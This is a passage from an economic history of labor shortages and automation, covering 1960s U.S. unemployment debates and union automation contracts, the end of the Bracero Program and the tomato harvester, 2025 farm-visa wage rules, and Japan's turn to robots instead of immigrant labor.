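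A national count of vacancies would have helped settle the matter, because structural unemployment should come with many unfilled jobs and weak demand with few. No federal agency made one. The pay test that Blank and Stigler had applied to engineers supported the council's position. Hourly earnings in manufacturing rose nearly 5 percent a year from 1955 to 1957, but only about 3 percent a year from 1960 to 1964.

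Congress passed the tax cut in February 1964. Unemployment fell from an average of 5.2 percent that year to 3.8 percent in 1966 and 3.5 percent in 1969. Killingsworth had expected a shortage of educated workers to keep unemployment at 4 percent or above.

Killingsworth still disagreed. He pointed out that the government had begun counting people in some of its work and training programs as employed, that the Vietnam draft had taken young men out of the civilian labor force, and that many poorly educated men had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. The armed forces grew by about 860,000 between 1965 and 1968. By a rough estimate, if all 860,000 had instead been unemployed civilians, the 1968 unemployment rate would have been about 4.6 percent rather than 3.6 percent, still well below the 5.7 percent of 1963. But the war also added to demand, so the tax cut does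 not explain the whole decline. Consumer prices rose by little more than 1 percent in 1964 but by more than 5 percent in 1969. Economists on the structural side had warned that extra demand would cause inflation, and their warning had some merit once unemployment fell below 4 percent.

The men who had stopped looking for work are harder to dismiss, because Killingsworth was most concerned about them and a lower unemployment rate did not help them. But the council made a much better forecast than he did of how many people employers would hire if demand were strong.

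### Contracts that put a price on displacement

Some employers and unions assumed that machines would eliminate jobs and bargained over who would pay. The meatpacker Armour closed six plants in 1959 and laid off about 5,000 people. In that year's contract, it agreed to pay up to $500,000, or about $100 for each person laid off, into an automation fund. A joint committee with neutral members would use the fund to study the problem and retrain workers.

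When Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant in 1960, the committee offered testing and training to more than 400 people. About 170 took the tests. The testers thought about 60 would benefit from retraining, and told the rest that their best hope was casual manual labor. Most had spent their working lives in a packinghouse and had little schooling. The experiment suggested that retraining alone would help only a minority of the displaced, even where the employer paid for it and the union supported it. The 1961 contract put more weight on the right to transfer to another Armour plant, with $65 a week for workers waiting for a place.

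West Coast dockworkers got a much larger sum. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union under Harry Bridges, had spent decades winning rules that spread the work among more men. Eight men were commonly assigned to each hatch of a ship, with four resting while the other four worked. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be unloaded onto the pier and reloaded onto another pallet. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), the union gave up most of these rules and let employers bring in labor-saving machines. The minimum crew in the hold fell to four men where machines stowed the cargo, but stayed larger where men handled it by hand.

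In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934–65* (1966), union delegates had voted in April 1960 to seek early retirement and earnings equal to at least 35 hours a week at the basic rate. The settlement also prohibited layoffs caused by automation. A man who retired with 25 years of service could collect $7,920.

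The wage guarantee applied only when hours fell because of the new methods, not because of "a drop in tonnage due to a decline in economic activity." The fund would therefore pay nothing if trade collapsed, or if trade grew as fast as output per man and so kept hours up. The agreement covered only men who were fully registered in 1960, "minus attrition," so it offered nothing to casual workers or later recruits.

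Almost all of the guarantee money went unspent. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history of San Francisco, the ports boomed in the early 1960s, in large part because of the Vietnam War, and $13 million was left when the contract ended in 1966. The union voted to distribute it as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time longshoremen. The $13 million figure is plausible. The parties had set aside about $2 million a year for the guarantee, or $11 million over the term, and the original $1.5 million and some interest would bring the total to about $13 million, so the guarantee had paid out almost nothing.

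The Vietnam War only partly explains why the guarantee paid nothing. American combat units first landed in Vietnam in March 1965, when the agreement had been in force for more than four years and had only 16 months to run. If machines had cut hours badly between 1961 and 1964, the guarantee would have paid out then. Ordinary trade was growing, older men were retiring with help from the same fund, and most general cargo was still shipped in separate crates and sacks that took many men to stow. War cargo added to a boom already under way. The unused guarantee shows that registered men had enough work, but it doesn't prove a labor shortage, because the employers and the union jointly controlled registration and could admit more men if they needed them.

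The boom affected what the two sides bargained for next. The 1966 contract dropped the 35-hour guarantee, which was already funded, while work was plentiful and just before containers began to replace loose cargo. Cranes loaded containers that had been packed at inland factories, so longshoremen never handled the goods inside. Five years later, lack of work was the central issue in a strike that closed the Pacific ports for 134 days. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974), the settlement of February 1972 brought back a guarantee, of 36 hours a week for fully registered men and 18 for the next class. The employers limited their liability to $5.2 million a year.

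The union's members still did better than most displaced workers. Air Freight News quotes Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, as concluding in 1979 that nobody had lost a job through layoff and that earnings had risen. Fairley was not neutral, but the record is consistent with his conclusion. The workforce shrank through attrition, from about 18,000 people covered by the contract in 1958 to 13,000 covered by the one signed in 1973.

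Kaiser Steel's plan went furthest in sharing the gains. Kaiser broke with the other steel companies during the 1959 strike and set up a committee with the United Steelworkers and outside experts. The committee's plan took effect at the mill in Fontana, California, in March 1963. Workers received 32.5 percent of any savings in labor and materials, measured against a fixed standard. Kaiser promised not to lay anyone off because of new machines or methods. Workers whose jobs disappeared went into a reserve and stayed on the payroll until attrition opened a place for them.

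In the first month the mill saved about $960,000, and nearly 4,000 workers shared about $312,000 of it, or some $80 each. The bonuses shrank in later years, and the plan caused friction between the workers who shared in the savings and those who kept their old incentive pay. Kaiser's promise protected workers from layoffs caused by technology but, like the dockworkers' guarantee, did not cover a fall in sales. Foreign steel took much of the West Coast market, and the promise did not help the workers who lost their jobs when Kaiser shut the Fontana mill in 1983.

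### The automation commission and the boom

While unions bargained company by company, senators wanted a national inquiry. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records the last of their hearings on the idea, held on July 6, 1964. Clark's subcommittee had already heard 26 witnesses on two proposals. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, wanted a commission on displaced workers, a problem he thought especially serious "in view of the current level of general unemployment." Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat, wanted one on how to use new technology to meet public needs. Clark hoped the commission would also consider how disarmament might affect employment. Congress combined the two proposals in August and asked for a report on the coming ten years.

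That March, more than thirty writers, scientists and activists, among them the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, had sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation," the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. The signers predicted that cybernation would allow almost unlimited output with ever fewer workers. They concluded that income could no longer be distributed through jobs, and that everyone should have a right to an adequate income whether or not they worked.

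The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress rejected that forecast. Its 14 members included Walter Reuther, who had warned of a depression at the 1955 hearings, Thomas Watson of IBM, and Robert Solow, an economist who had worked for Heller's council. The commission's *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) reported that output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the 35 years before the end of the war. Outside farming, the growth rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent. The commission saw a real acceleration but no sharp break, and did not expect one in the next decade.

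Their explanation of unemployment was close to the council's. Machines helped to decide which workers lost their jobs and where, but total demand decided how many were unemployed and for how long. In their phrase, "technology eliminates jobs, not work." The underlying arithmetic is that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than

growth of the labor force + growth of output per hour − yearly decline in hours worked.

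Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose from about 3 percent to 5.5 percent. The commissioners calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have prevented the rise. Their estimate was too low because they assumed that output per hour would have grown no faster, and it usually does when business is good. By a rule of thumb that the economist Arthur Okun published in 1962, lowering unemployment by one point took about 3 percent more output, so the country needed growth of about 3.5 percent a year, 1.1 points more than it had. This larger shortfall in demand supports the commissioners' diagnosis.

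They did not think full employment would be enough, so they asked Congress to make the government an employer of last resort for people who could not find work even in good times, starting with about 500,000 public jobs at about $2 billion a year. They also proposed a minimum income for families, which they justified by existing poverty rather than by the prospect of a world without work. Nearly 35 million Americans were poor in 1963, and about half of them lived in households whose breadwinner had a full-time job. The other proposals included a computerized system for matching people with jobs, and permanent help with moving for families in declining areas. Watson dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them.

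Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, and falling unemployment made it seem even less urgent. The unemployment rate was above 5 percent when Congress created the commission. By the time the commission reported, in February 1966, the rate was about 4 percent and falling, and officials had begun to worry about inflation. The commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, acknowledged this in the introduction, but wrote that the issues remained as pressing as before and that recent events had not altered the recommendations.

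Congress did not act on the proposal for public jobs. Ginzberg's committee had discussed the idea in 1965 and set it aside. He cites the booming job market and the cost of the Vietnam War as reasons. The war's cost may have mattered as much as the job market, since it also held back projects unrelated to the unemployment rate. A secret presidential task force on schools in poor city neighborhoods was about to propose spending $13 billion to $14 billion a year when a White House aide came to a meeting and confiscated every copy of the draft. Instead of creating public jobs, Johnson turned to business leaders, who in the late 1960s hired large numbers of Black workers they had previously shut out. Many of those workers were the first to lose their jobs in the downturn of the early 1970s.

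That downturn revived the idea of public jobs. President Nixon vetoed a bill that included them in 1970, comparing them to the leaf-raking jobs of the New Deal, but with unemployment near 6 percent he accepted about 200,000 such jobs in 1971, partly for returning soldiers. In 1969 he had proposed a minimum income for families with children, which the House passed but the Senate did not. In 1972 Congress created a national minimum income for old, blind or disabled people, few of whom anyone expected to work.

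### From the displaced to the disadvantaged

The training act changed too, starting before the boom. Within a year of the program's start, Labor Department researchers noticed that many applicants had little schooling. The department had expected mainly skilled workers who had lost their jobs to automation. Congress and the department opened the program further to young people and to instruction in basic reading and arithmetic. After the 1965 riots in Los Angeles and other cities, officials came to see training as a remedy for poverty and racial exclusion.

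As the economy boomed, employers rehired most of the experienced workers for whom Congress had written the law, without any help from a training program. Mullin dates the shift in emphasis to the years when unemployment fell below 4 percent. In 1966 the Labor Department set a goal of devoting about 65 percent of its training effort to the disadvantaged and 35 percent to occupations that were short of workers, which left no separate share for displaced workers. Senators went back to the shortage argument with the *Manpower Development and Training Act Amendments*, a bill from the Congress of 1965–66 that would have offered part-time training in trades with "critical skill shortages," even to people who already had jobs.

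This was a reasonable use of the money while work was plentiful, because poor and badly schooled people needed help more than a laid-off machinist who could find another job in a few weeks. But the change outlasted the boom. By the time Congress replaced the act with the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act in December 1973, the oil embargo had started and a severe recession was beginning. The new law gave local officials control of most of the money and directed them to serve the people "most in need," especially those with low incomes. It was not aimed at steel and auto workers who had earned good wages until they were laid off.

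## Immigration limits and farm machines, 1921 to 1980

The retraining law and the automation contracts of the 1960s did little for people who picked crops. Few farm workers belonged to a union, and most of the New Deal's labor laws did not cover them. According to *Contradictory Impacts*, a history of the tomato harvest by The Henry Ford museum, lobbyists for growers and food processors had persuaded lawmakers to exempt farm workers from rules on minimum wages, maximum hours and workers' compensation.

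On farms, the dispute over labor shortages was mostly about immigration. Growers said Americans would not do the work, while their opponents said Americans would do it for better pay or machines would do it instead. Congress cut off a large supply of foreign workers twice, in the 1920s and at the end of 1964, and economists have since used both episodes to test these claims.

### The quotas of 1921 and 1924

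Close to a million Europeans a year came to the United States in the early twentieth century. The farm lobby opposed limits, saying that immigrants did work the American-born refused. Jeremiah Jenks, a Cornell economist on a commission Congress had set up to study immigration, argued that the supply of immigrants had kept wages from rising.

In 1921, Congress capped immigration from each European country at 3 percent of the number of its natives living in the United States in 1910. A 1924 law lowered the cap to 2 percent and moved the base year back to 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. The share of immigrants from those regions fell from 70 percent in the 1910s to 15 percent after 1924. Neither law limited immigration from Mexico or Canada.

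The quotas restricted Italians and Russians much more than Germans and Irish, so they affected some places more than others. *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to compare 460 local areas. If two counties had equal numbers of immigrants, but all were Italian in one and German in the other, the Italian county should lose most of its new arrivals after 1924 and the German county few. Any difference that opens up between the counties afterward is probably due to the quotas.

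American-born workers in the places that lost the most immigrants were no more likely to move up to better-paid occupations than those elsewhere. In towns and cities, other people replaced the immigrants, with about 2.6 moving in for every 1.5 immigrants lost per 100 residents. Roughly a quarter of the newcomers came from Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean. Factories in these cities did not install more machinery per worker.

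In rural areas nobody replaced the missing immigrants. Farmers planted more wheat, which needed relatively little labor, and less hay and corn. For each percentage point of exposure to the quotas, spending on farm labor fell by about 3.5 percent. Mining had no machine ready to replace the lost workers. In 1900, 41 percent of miners were foreign-born, and in 1920 workers in many mines still drilled, blasted and loaded by hand. States that lost more immigrants then had fewer miners and less equipment per miner, and machines did not take over much of the work until the 1940s.

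The evidence on both farms and wages is limited. The census did not record wages until 1940, so Abramitzky and colleagues predicted each man's income from his occupation, age and state. A farmhand who got a raise but stayed a farmhand would look no better off. In manufacturing, where they had wage data, pay rose by about 1 percent for each point of immigrant loss, though the estimate is only borderline significant. They also had no count of tractors from before the quotas, so they inferred mechanization from changes in crops. Horse and mule numbers did not fall faster in the affected places, though one would expect them to if tractors had been replacing the animals there. Other economists, among them Byron Lew and Bruce Cater, have linked the slowdown in immigration more directly to tractors on the northern plains.

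### Braceros and the going wage

The Bracero Program began in August 1942, when the United States agreed with Mexico to bring in farm workers during the war. Growers wanted to keep the program afterward, and in 1951 Congress passed a temporary law to govern it, then extended the law several times. From 1952 to 1959 an average of 335,000 Mexicans a year worked on American farms, usually on contracts of six weeks to six months.

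Under the 1951 law, growers could have braceros only where the Secretary of Labor certified that there were too few domestic workers and that hiring foreigners would not hurt domestic workers' pay. In practice, officials asked whether Americans would take the job at the "prevailing wage," which in a district full of braceros was whatever growers already paid the braceros. A grower could offer that wage, get few American applicants, and qualify for more braceros the next year.

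Flavio Martinez, who first came to California as a bracero, recalled earning 10 cents for each 50-pound box of tomatoes, or about 70 cents to a dollar an hour. *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978), an article in Science for the People by two groups campaigning for farm workers, includes his account and reports that the rate for picking tomatoes did not change for a decade. If so, growers reported a shortage year after year without raising pay, which suggests that they could have filled more jobs and chose not to. Some of their advisers saw raising pay as the problem. In 1918, for example, Richard Adams, an agricultural economist at Berkeley, treated rising farm wages as evidence of a shortage.

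Opponents of the bracero program thought its harm to wages was obvious, but they had little evidence. One sociologist told Congress in 1961 that it had repealed the law of supply and demand by extending the program, and President Kennedy said the harm to domestic workers "is clear" when he signed another extension that October. Kennedy relied largely on a 1959 report by Labor Department consultants, who collected stories of employers underpaying braceros but did not use the farm wage figures the government already published.

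In March 1962 the administration required growers to offer braceros at least the average farm wage in their state, which in some districts was far above what they had been paying. Growers warned that the California tomato industry could not survive without braceros. Congress let the program expire on December 31, 1964.

### Wages after the braceros left

The Secretary of Labor soon announced that the end of the bracero program had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. He pointed to rising domestic employment in three states but did not check whether it was also rising in states that had never used braceros.

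Clemens, Lewis and Postel made that comparison half a century later in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018). No one had compiled state-by-state counts of braceros, so they assembled them from records in government archives and presidential libraries. In six states (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas), braceros had made up more than 20 percent of seasonal farm workers in 1955. Some other states had used a few braceros, and the rest had used none. If the program had held wages down, wages should have risen fastest after 1964 in the six states that lost the most workers.

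They first worked out how large the rise should have been. In a standard model of farm production with postwar figures, the wage goes up by about 0.4 percent for each percentage point of the workforce that leaves, as long as farmers do not change their methods. A state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce should therefore have seen a raise of

0.4 × 30 ≈ 12 percent.

If farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used, the figure drops to about 3 percent.

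After the bracero program ended, farm wages rose at similar rates in states that had relied heavily on braceros and states that had used a few, and more slowly in both than in states that had used none. The estimated effect on wages was slightly negative, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and precise enough to rule out even a 3 percent raise. The program's end did not affect the number of domestic seasonal workers either. Varden Fuller noted with surprise at the time that California farm wages rose in 1965 and 1966 at nearly the national rate.

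Mexicans working without papers might have taken the braceros' places, which would explain why wages did not change. Clemens and colleagues doubt that this happened quickly, because officials recorded more than 99.5 percent of the braceros who came in 1963 and 1964 as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not jump in the following years. The program's gradual decline is a harder problem for the comparison. Admissions fell from about 445,000 in 1956 to fewer than 180,000 in 1964, partly because of the 1962 wage rule and partly because cotton growers were buying machines, so some of the adjustment was over by the time the law expired. Basing the comparison on each state's reliance on braceros in 1955 helps, but it cannot fully separate the effects of ending the program from those of mechanization already under way.

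One study did find large gains for domestic workers. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarizes doctoral work by the economist Donald Wise, who estimated that in California's winter melons the end of the program raised wages by 67 percent and multiplied domestic employment by 2.5, while total employment fell by 22 percent and output by 23 percent. These figures imply that braceros had held roughly two-thirds of the melon jobs, and that Americans took about two-thirds of those while the rest disappeared. Both Wise's result and the finding for whole states can be true, because melon pickers were a small part of any state's farm workforce and growers had no machine to pick melons.

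### Crops with a machine and crops without one

Clemens and colleagues offer an explanation for why losing so many workers would leave the average wage unchanged. It applies where farmers are already using an old method and a new one side by side. In 1965, harvesting an acre of tomatoes took about 113 hours of work by hand and 61 hours by machine. Suppose a district has 1,000 acres and workers who can supply 100,000 hours. It can harvest 750 acres by hand and 250 by machine. If the government sends home workers who supplied 30,000 of those hours, the district can still harvest the whole crop by using machines on about 830 acres.

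Wages need not rise in the process. Suppose the machine saves 52 hours of labor an acre but adds $78 in other costs. At $1.50 an hour, the two methods cost the same and growers use both. At $1.60, every grower would want a machine and look for fewer workers, and the wage would fall back. The wage stays level only while some growers still pick by hand and can switch. If no machine exists, wages rise until growers give up the crop.

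Output should therefore have fallen after 1964 only in crops that lacked machines, and this is largely what happened. Growers could buy machines for tomatoes and cotton, and output of both in the bracero states fell only a little and soon recovered. Machines did only part of the work in sugar beets, where output fell further and stayed down longer. For most other crops that had relied on braceros, including lettuce, strawberries, asparagus, celery, citrus and melons, growers had no machine that could replace the pickers. Clemens and colleagues followed six such crops and found large and lasting declines in five.

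Farms therefore mechanized some crops, as some people had predicted, and production of others fell, as growers had predicted. A few economists had foreseen the effect on workers. Lamar Jones and James Christian wrote in 1965 that mechanization would almost completely cancel any gain in wages.

Farmers who bought tomato or cotton machines in 1965 were using existing inventions. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2021), Shmuel San asked whether the end of the bracero program also led to new ones. San used a text search to match 16 crops with 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985. The foreign share of seasonal work on these crops in 1964 ranged from 2 percent for tobacco to 55 percent for lettuce.

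Before 1965 patenting for the two kinds of crops moved together. Afterward it rose in the crops that had relied on braceros and barely changed in the others. Each additional percentage point of foreign workers went with about 3.3 percent more patents a year. For a crop whose foreign share was 16.4 points higher than another's, a typical gap in this sample, the increase was

exp(3.26 × 0.164) − 1 ≈ 71 percent,

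or nearly three more patents a year on top of an average of about four. The effect peaked three or four years after the program ended and lasted into the 1980s. It was strongest for the tasks that needed the most labor, as the theory of labor-saving technology predicts. Inventors reacted so fast that some of them probably had designs nearly ready and only then saw a reason to file. The result rests on 16 crops, but it holds up when San predicts each crop's reliance on braceros from how far from Mexico farmers grew it.

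Many of these patents did not lead to a working harvester. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign workers in the sample, and crews still cut most of it by hand sixty years later. San also found that farmland in counties that had depended more on braceros lost value relative to other land in the participating states. So growers were right that the program mattered to them, and new technology did not make up for losing it.

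### The tomato harvester

The University of California started work on the tomato harvester in 1942, the year the first braceros arrived. According to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*, the plant breeder Jack Hanna began that year to look for a tomato that would ripen all at once and survive rough handling. In 1949 the engineer Coby Lorenzen joined the project to build a machine that would cut the vines, lift them and shake off the fruit. The designers could not get the last step to work until the late 1950s, when another Davis engineer found a better way to separate tomatoes from vines. Hanna later explained that he had seen "nationality after nationality in the fields" and thought growers might someday run out of them. Workers were plentiful during most of the research, so it was driven by an expected shortage rather than an existing one.

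The California manufacturer Blackwelder sold the first machines commercially in the early 1960s, but few growers wanted them at first. De la Peña (2013) reports that in 1963 about 60 machines picked 1 percent of the state's processing tomatoes, which are used for canning and ketchup. In 1965, the first season without braceros, 232 machines picked about a quarter of the crop, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016). By 1968 more than 1,450 machines were picking 95 percent. Vegetable Growers News says machines reached that share in 1970, but by either date the change took no more than five or six seasons. Ohio's tomato growers, who had not depended on braceros, did not switch to machines as quickly.

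The end of the bracero program explains when tomato growers switched to machines better than it explains why they switched. In 1965 harvesting by machine cost a little under $10 a ton, against about $17 by hand. With a gap that large, growers would probably have bought the machines eventually even if the braceros had stayed. Before 1965 cheap labor made it easy to put off buying expensive machines and changing tomato varieties, until the loss of the braceros forced the decision.

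Martinez remembered 1965 fondly, because pay for picking jumped once the braceros were gone and it looked as if the new rate would draw enough people to the fields. After the machines arrived, workers rode on the harvester and sorted fruit from a conveyor belt. They earned about $1.40 an hour, 25 cents less than the average hand picker, and could no longer set their own pace.

Writers commonly say that the harvester put 32,000 farm workers out of work. The figure is the difference between the harvest workforces of 1964 and 1972, which The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle* gives as 50,000 and 18,000. But 1964 was the last year of the Bracero Program, and braceros had done most of the picking. Many of the 32,000 therefore lost their jobs because Congress ended the program, before the machines spread. The machines eliminated jobs that would have gone to the braceros' replacements, settled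 immigrants like Martinez and other Americans, at the higher pay of 1965. Those jobs existed for only a season or two, so their loss hardly shows in the statistics.

By 1976 the harvest workforce had recovered to 27,000, because farmers were growing more tomatoes. That year growers began to install electronic sorters, which used light sensors to tell green tomatoes from red ones. The sorters cut the crew on a harvester from 15 or 20 people to between two and six. Science for the People reports that they replaced 5,000 workers in that first harvest. Martinez, who had worked on the same ranch for eight years, returned in July 1977 and found that the foreman had no work for him. The sorters had trouble with rotten fruit late in the season, so growers still needed thousands of migrants, but for one or two weeks instead of eight.

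Small growers lost out too. A harvester cost about $25,000 and paid off only on 125 acres or more, but the average grower had 45. The writer Ildi Carlisle-Cummins reports that 4,428 of 5,000 growers left the business within five years, and Science for the People reports that 85 percent of 4,000 left within ten. By another count, the state had only 1,072 tomato growers in 1964 and still had 845 in 1975. These counts cannot all describe the same group, but the sources agree that the remaining farms became much larger.

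### What it would have cost to pay the pickers

In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated that the harvester brought society gross returns of about 1,000 percent on all the public and private money spent on research. They concluded that the returns would still have been highly favorable if the displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. No one compensated the pickers, who had no organization and so made no demand for it.

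A rough calculation with figures from the period shows why the gains were large enough. Hand picking an acre took 113 hours at about $1.65, and machine harvesting took 61 hours at $1.40. An acre yielded about 21.5 tons. The wages that workers lost on each ton were therefore

(113 × $1.65 − 61 × $1.40) / 21.5 ≈ $4.70.

Phillip Parsons, a farm adviser at the university, estimated that the machine cut the cost of a ton of tomatoes by $7.25. Growers could have repaid displaced workers all their lost wages, even if none found another job, and kept about $2.50 a ton. Economists call this a potential gain for everyone, which becomes an actual gain only if growers compensate the workers.

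West Coast dockworkers traded their work rules for a $29 million fund five years before most tomato growers switched to harvesting machines. The dockworkers could close the ports if employers refused, but tomato pickers could not stop the harvest, because growers had been hiring workers from abroad. The arguments about how much machines would save were much the same in both cases, but bargaining power decided who received the gain.

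How growers, canners and shoppers split the gain is less clear. Science for the People calculated that the saving could have lowered the price of a can by about 3 percent, but the price of canned tomatoes rose 111 percent between 1964 and the mid-1970s, while food prices in general rose 90 percent. That comparison doesn't prove canners kept the money, since other costs also rose. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, an article by agricultural economists in Choices, argues that consumers gained from lower prices. It also treats the harvester's total effect on jobs as unknown, because a larger crop required more workers in canneries and at other stages of production. But cannery jobs did not necessarily go to people who had lost picking jobs, and the season for both was short.

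### The fight over public research

The public had paid for most of the research, which gave the workers' supporters a reason to criticize it. In the late 1970s, the university's Davis and Riverside campuses were running 29 mechanization projects that cost $1.8 million a year, 93 percent of it public money. In August 1976, 250 unemployed tomato workers picketed the Davis campus.

Cesar Chavez's union, the United Farm Workers, took the matter to the California Assembly in April 1977. Its spokesman, Michael Linfield, asked the state to suspend research that displaced workers until someone had studied its social effects and the state had arranged compensation. He did not ask for a ban on machines. The Assembly added a milder measure to the university's budget, requiring "social impact reports" on such research. A university vice-president objected that researchers needed freedom of inquiry,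 the university lobbied hard, and the legislature removed the requirement.

Growers' and researchers' own remarks weakened the claim that the machines were only a response to a shortage. After Chavez led 8,000 workers on strike in the Salinas Valley in 1970, lettuce growers gave the university $13,500 toward a mechanical picker. Its designer, Roger Garrett, recommended it by saying, "The machine won't strike," and the dean of agriculture at Davis said fear of a strike drove growers to mechanize. A strike leaves an employer without workers, but people who refuse to work at the offered wage are still in the labor market.

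In 1979 a legal aid group, California Rural Legal Assistance, sued the university. CapRadio, a Sacramento public radio station, reports that the group represented nearly 20 farm workers and accused six of the university's regents, among others, of profiting personally from the harvester. According to Vandermeer (1981), the suit asked the court to stop the university from spending public funds on research of this kind. A trial judge ruled in 1987 that the university had to consider small farmers in its federally funded research, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1989, and the university won.

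Bob Bergland, President Carter's Secretary of Agriculture, had already sided with the workers. In 1979 he said he would not "put federal money into any project that reduces the need for farm labor." *Fruit Growers, It's Time to Mechanize or Die Trying*, in the trade magazine Growing Produce, quotes the line from a 2000 article that blamed Bergland's policy for feeding a movement against farm machines. In 1955 and 1962, Congress had welcomed factory machines and promised help to the workers they displaced. Bergland instead proposed to hold back farm machines, which did nothing for the pickers the harvester had already replaced.

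Bergland left office in January 1981, so he can account for only part of the slowdown in farm mechanization that followed. By then, many immigrants were coming to work on farms without authorization. A passage quoted on the advocacy site Open Borders cites the economist Orachos Napasintuwong, who argues that this supply of workers reduced the incentive for labor-saving technology. According to the passage, machines spread quickly in the 1960s and early 1970s and more slowly afterward. American growers could still hire immigrants, unlike most Japanese manufacturers in the same years. Most crops that had no good machine in 1965 still had none.

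### The shortage argument in farm policy since 2025

Today's seasonal farm visa, the H-2A, has nearly the same two conditions as the 1951 bracero law. An employer must show that too few American workers are available and that hiring foreigners will not hurt the pay of Americans in similar jobs. To enforce the second condition, the Labor Department sets a minimum wage for these jobs in each state, a practice that developed from the 1962 rule for braceros. The visa has no annual limit. In fiscal year 2024 the department approved about 385,000 jobs, eight times as many as in 2005 and not far below the Bracero Program's peak.

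On October 2, 2025, the department lowered the minimum. Its new rule divided jobs into two skill levels, with a lower rate for the less skilled, and let employers pay foreign workers less because they receive free housing. The department justified the change by citing a labor shortage. It argued that stricter immigration enforcement had nearly stopped the arrival of unauthorized workers and that too few Americans would take the jobs, so growers needed cheaper legal labor to keep food production stable. The rule took effect immediately, in time for growers planning the 2026 season. The department estimated that it would transfer about $2.5 billion a year from workers to employers. The United Farm Workers sued in November.

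A rule that lowers pay in response to a shortage makes Americans less likely to apply, which helps create the lack of American workers that entitles growers to more visas. The bracero program's prevailing wage had the same circular effect. Growers reply that they compete with farms in Mexico and elsewhere that pay far less, and that if wages rose much further they would stop growing the crop instead of hiring Americans. Production did fall after 1964 where no machine was available, which gives their argument some support.

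Meanwhile, the Agriculture Department was promoting machines. In July 2025 Secretary Brooke Rollins told reporters that the long-term answer to farm labor was automation, along with some changes to the visa rules. She added that the country had plenty of potential workers among adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. That month Congress raised the guaranteed budget of the main federal program for fruit and vegetable research, which funds mechanization among other work, from $80 million to $175 million a year. Forty-six years earlier, federal policy had been to refuse money for labor-saving research.

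These policies work against each other. Growers weigh the price of a robot against the cost of a seasonal worker, and the October rule reduced that cost. If the evidence from the 1960s still holds, growers will buy fewer harvesting robots, and inventors will develop fewer, than they would have at the old wage. Where growers do adopt robots, the workers they replace will have even less claim to help than the tomato pickers had. An H-2A worker's job ends with the season, so a grower who has bought a machine can request fewer visas the next spring without laying anyone off.

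## Japan: robots instead of immigrants, 1960s to 2020s

Japanese manufacturers had a better-documented labor shortage in the 1960s than American growers did after losing the braceros in 1964. The growers could soon hire other immigrants, but the Japanese manufacturers hired almost no foreigners. Japan went on to install more industrial robots than any other country, and its unions rarely fought them. People who cite labor shortages to argue for automation therefore often point to Japan as proof that machines can replace immigrants without putting anyone out of work.

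### A boom without guest workers

West Germany also boomed after the war and ran short of workers. It signed its first recruitment agreement, with Italy, in 1955. When it stopped recruiting in 1973, about 2.6 million foreigners worked there, roughly one employee in nine. Japanese companies began asking for unskilled foreign workers in the mid-1960s, according to EN-ICHI, a Japanese publication on family and community, but the government refused in its 1967 employment plan.

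Rising pay supports the companies' claim of a shortage. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's review of the 1967 labor market, *昭和42年 労働経済の分析*, records the largest wage increases since 1954. In the second half of that year, job openings outnumbered applicants even when new school leavers were excluded, according to the chapter *昭和42年労働経済の特徴*. But officials noticed that middle-aged workers were easier to find than young ones, and they urged employers to hire older people and women instead of holding out for school leavers. Japanese companies paid by seniority, so a school leaver cost much less than a 45-year-old, and part of the shortage was therefore a lack of cheap workers.

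Scholars disagree about why Japan did not recruit foreign workers as West Germany did. One explanation is that Japan did not need them because millions of people were still leaving its farms. Chiavacci (2005), in *Vom Nichtimmigrationsland zum Immigrationsland*, rejects this because by the late 1960s Japan's labor shortage was at least as severe as the one that had led Western Europe to recruit around 1960. Another explanation is that the Japanese thought of themselves as a single people whom immigration would dilute, but many Germans thought of Germany the same way and it still recruited.

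The sociologist David Bartram gave a third answer, which Chiavacci summarizes. Small firms suffered most from the shortage but had little political influence, so Japanese officials could ignore them and force them to raise productivity instead of hiring foreign workers. Chiavacci objects that Japanese ministries were often divided over immigration, and that official refusal cannot explain why hardly any workers came illegally. South Korea and Taiwan also industrialized without immigrants. In the 1960s East Asia had few of the recruiters, relatives abroad and established routes that help people move for work. If Chiavacci is right, it was easy for the Japanese government to refuse immigrants because few foreigners were trying to come.

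### Robots arrived after the shortage

Robots did little to relieve the shortage of the 1960s. Joseph Engelberger, the American who sold the first industrial robots, lectured to about 700 executives in Tokyo in 1966, according to Kawasaki Robotics' *The Day Industrial Robots Were Introduced in Japan*. Kawasaki built the first Japanese-made model in 1969. It cost 12 million yen, or 400 times a university graduate's starting monthly salary. Factories relied mainly on school leavers, farmers who came for the winter, married women working part-time, and simpler machines.

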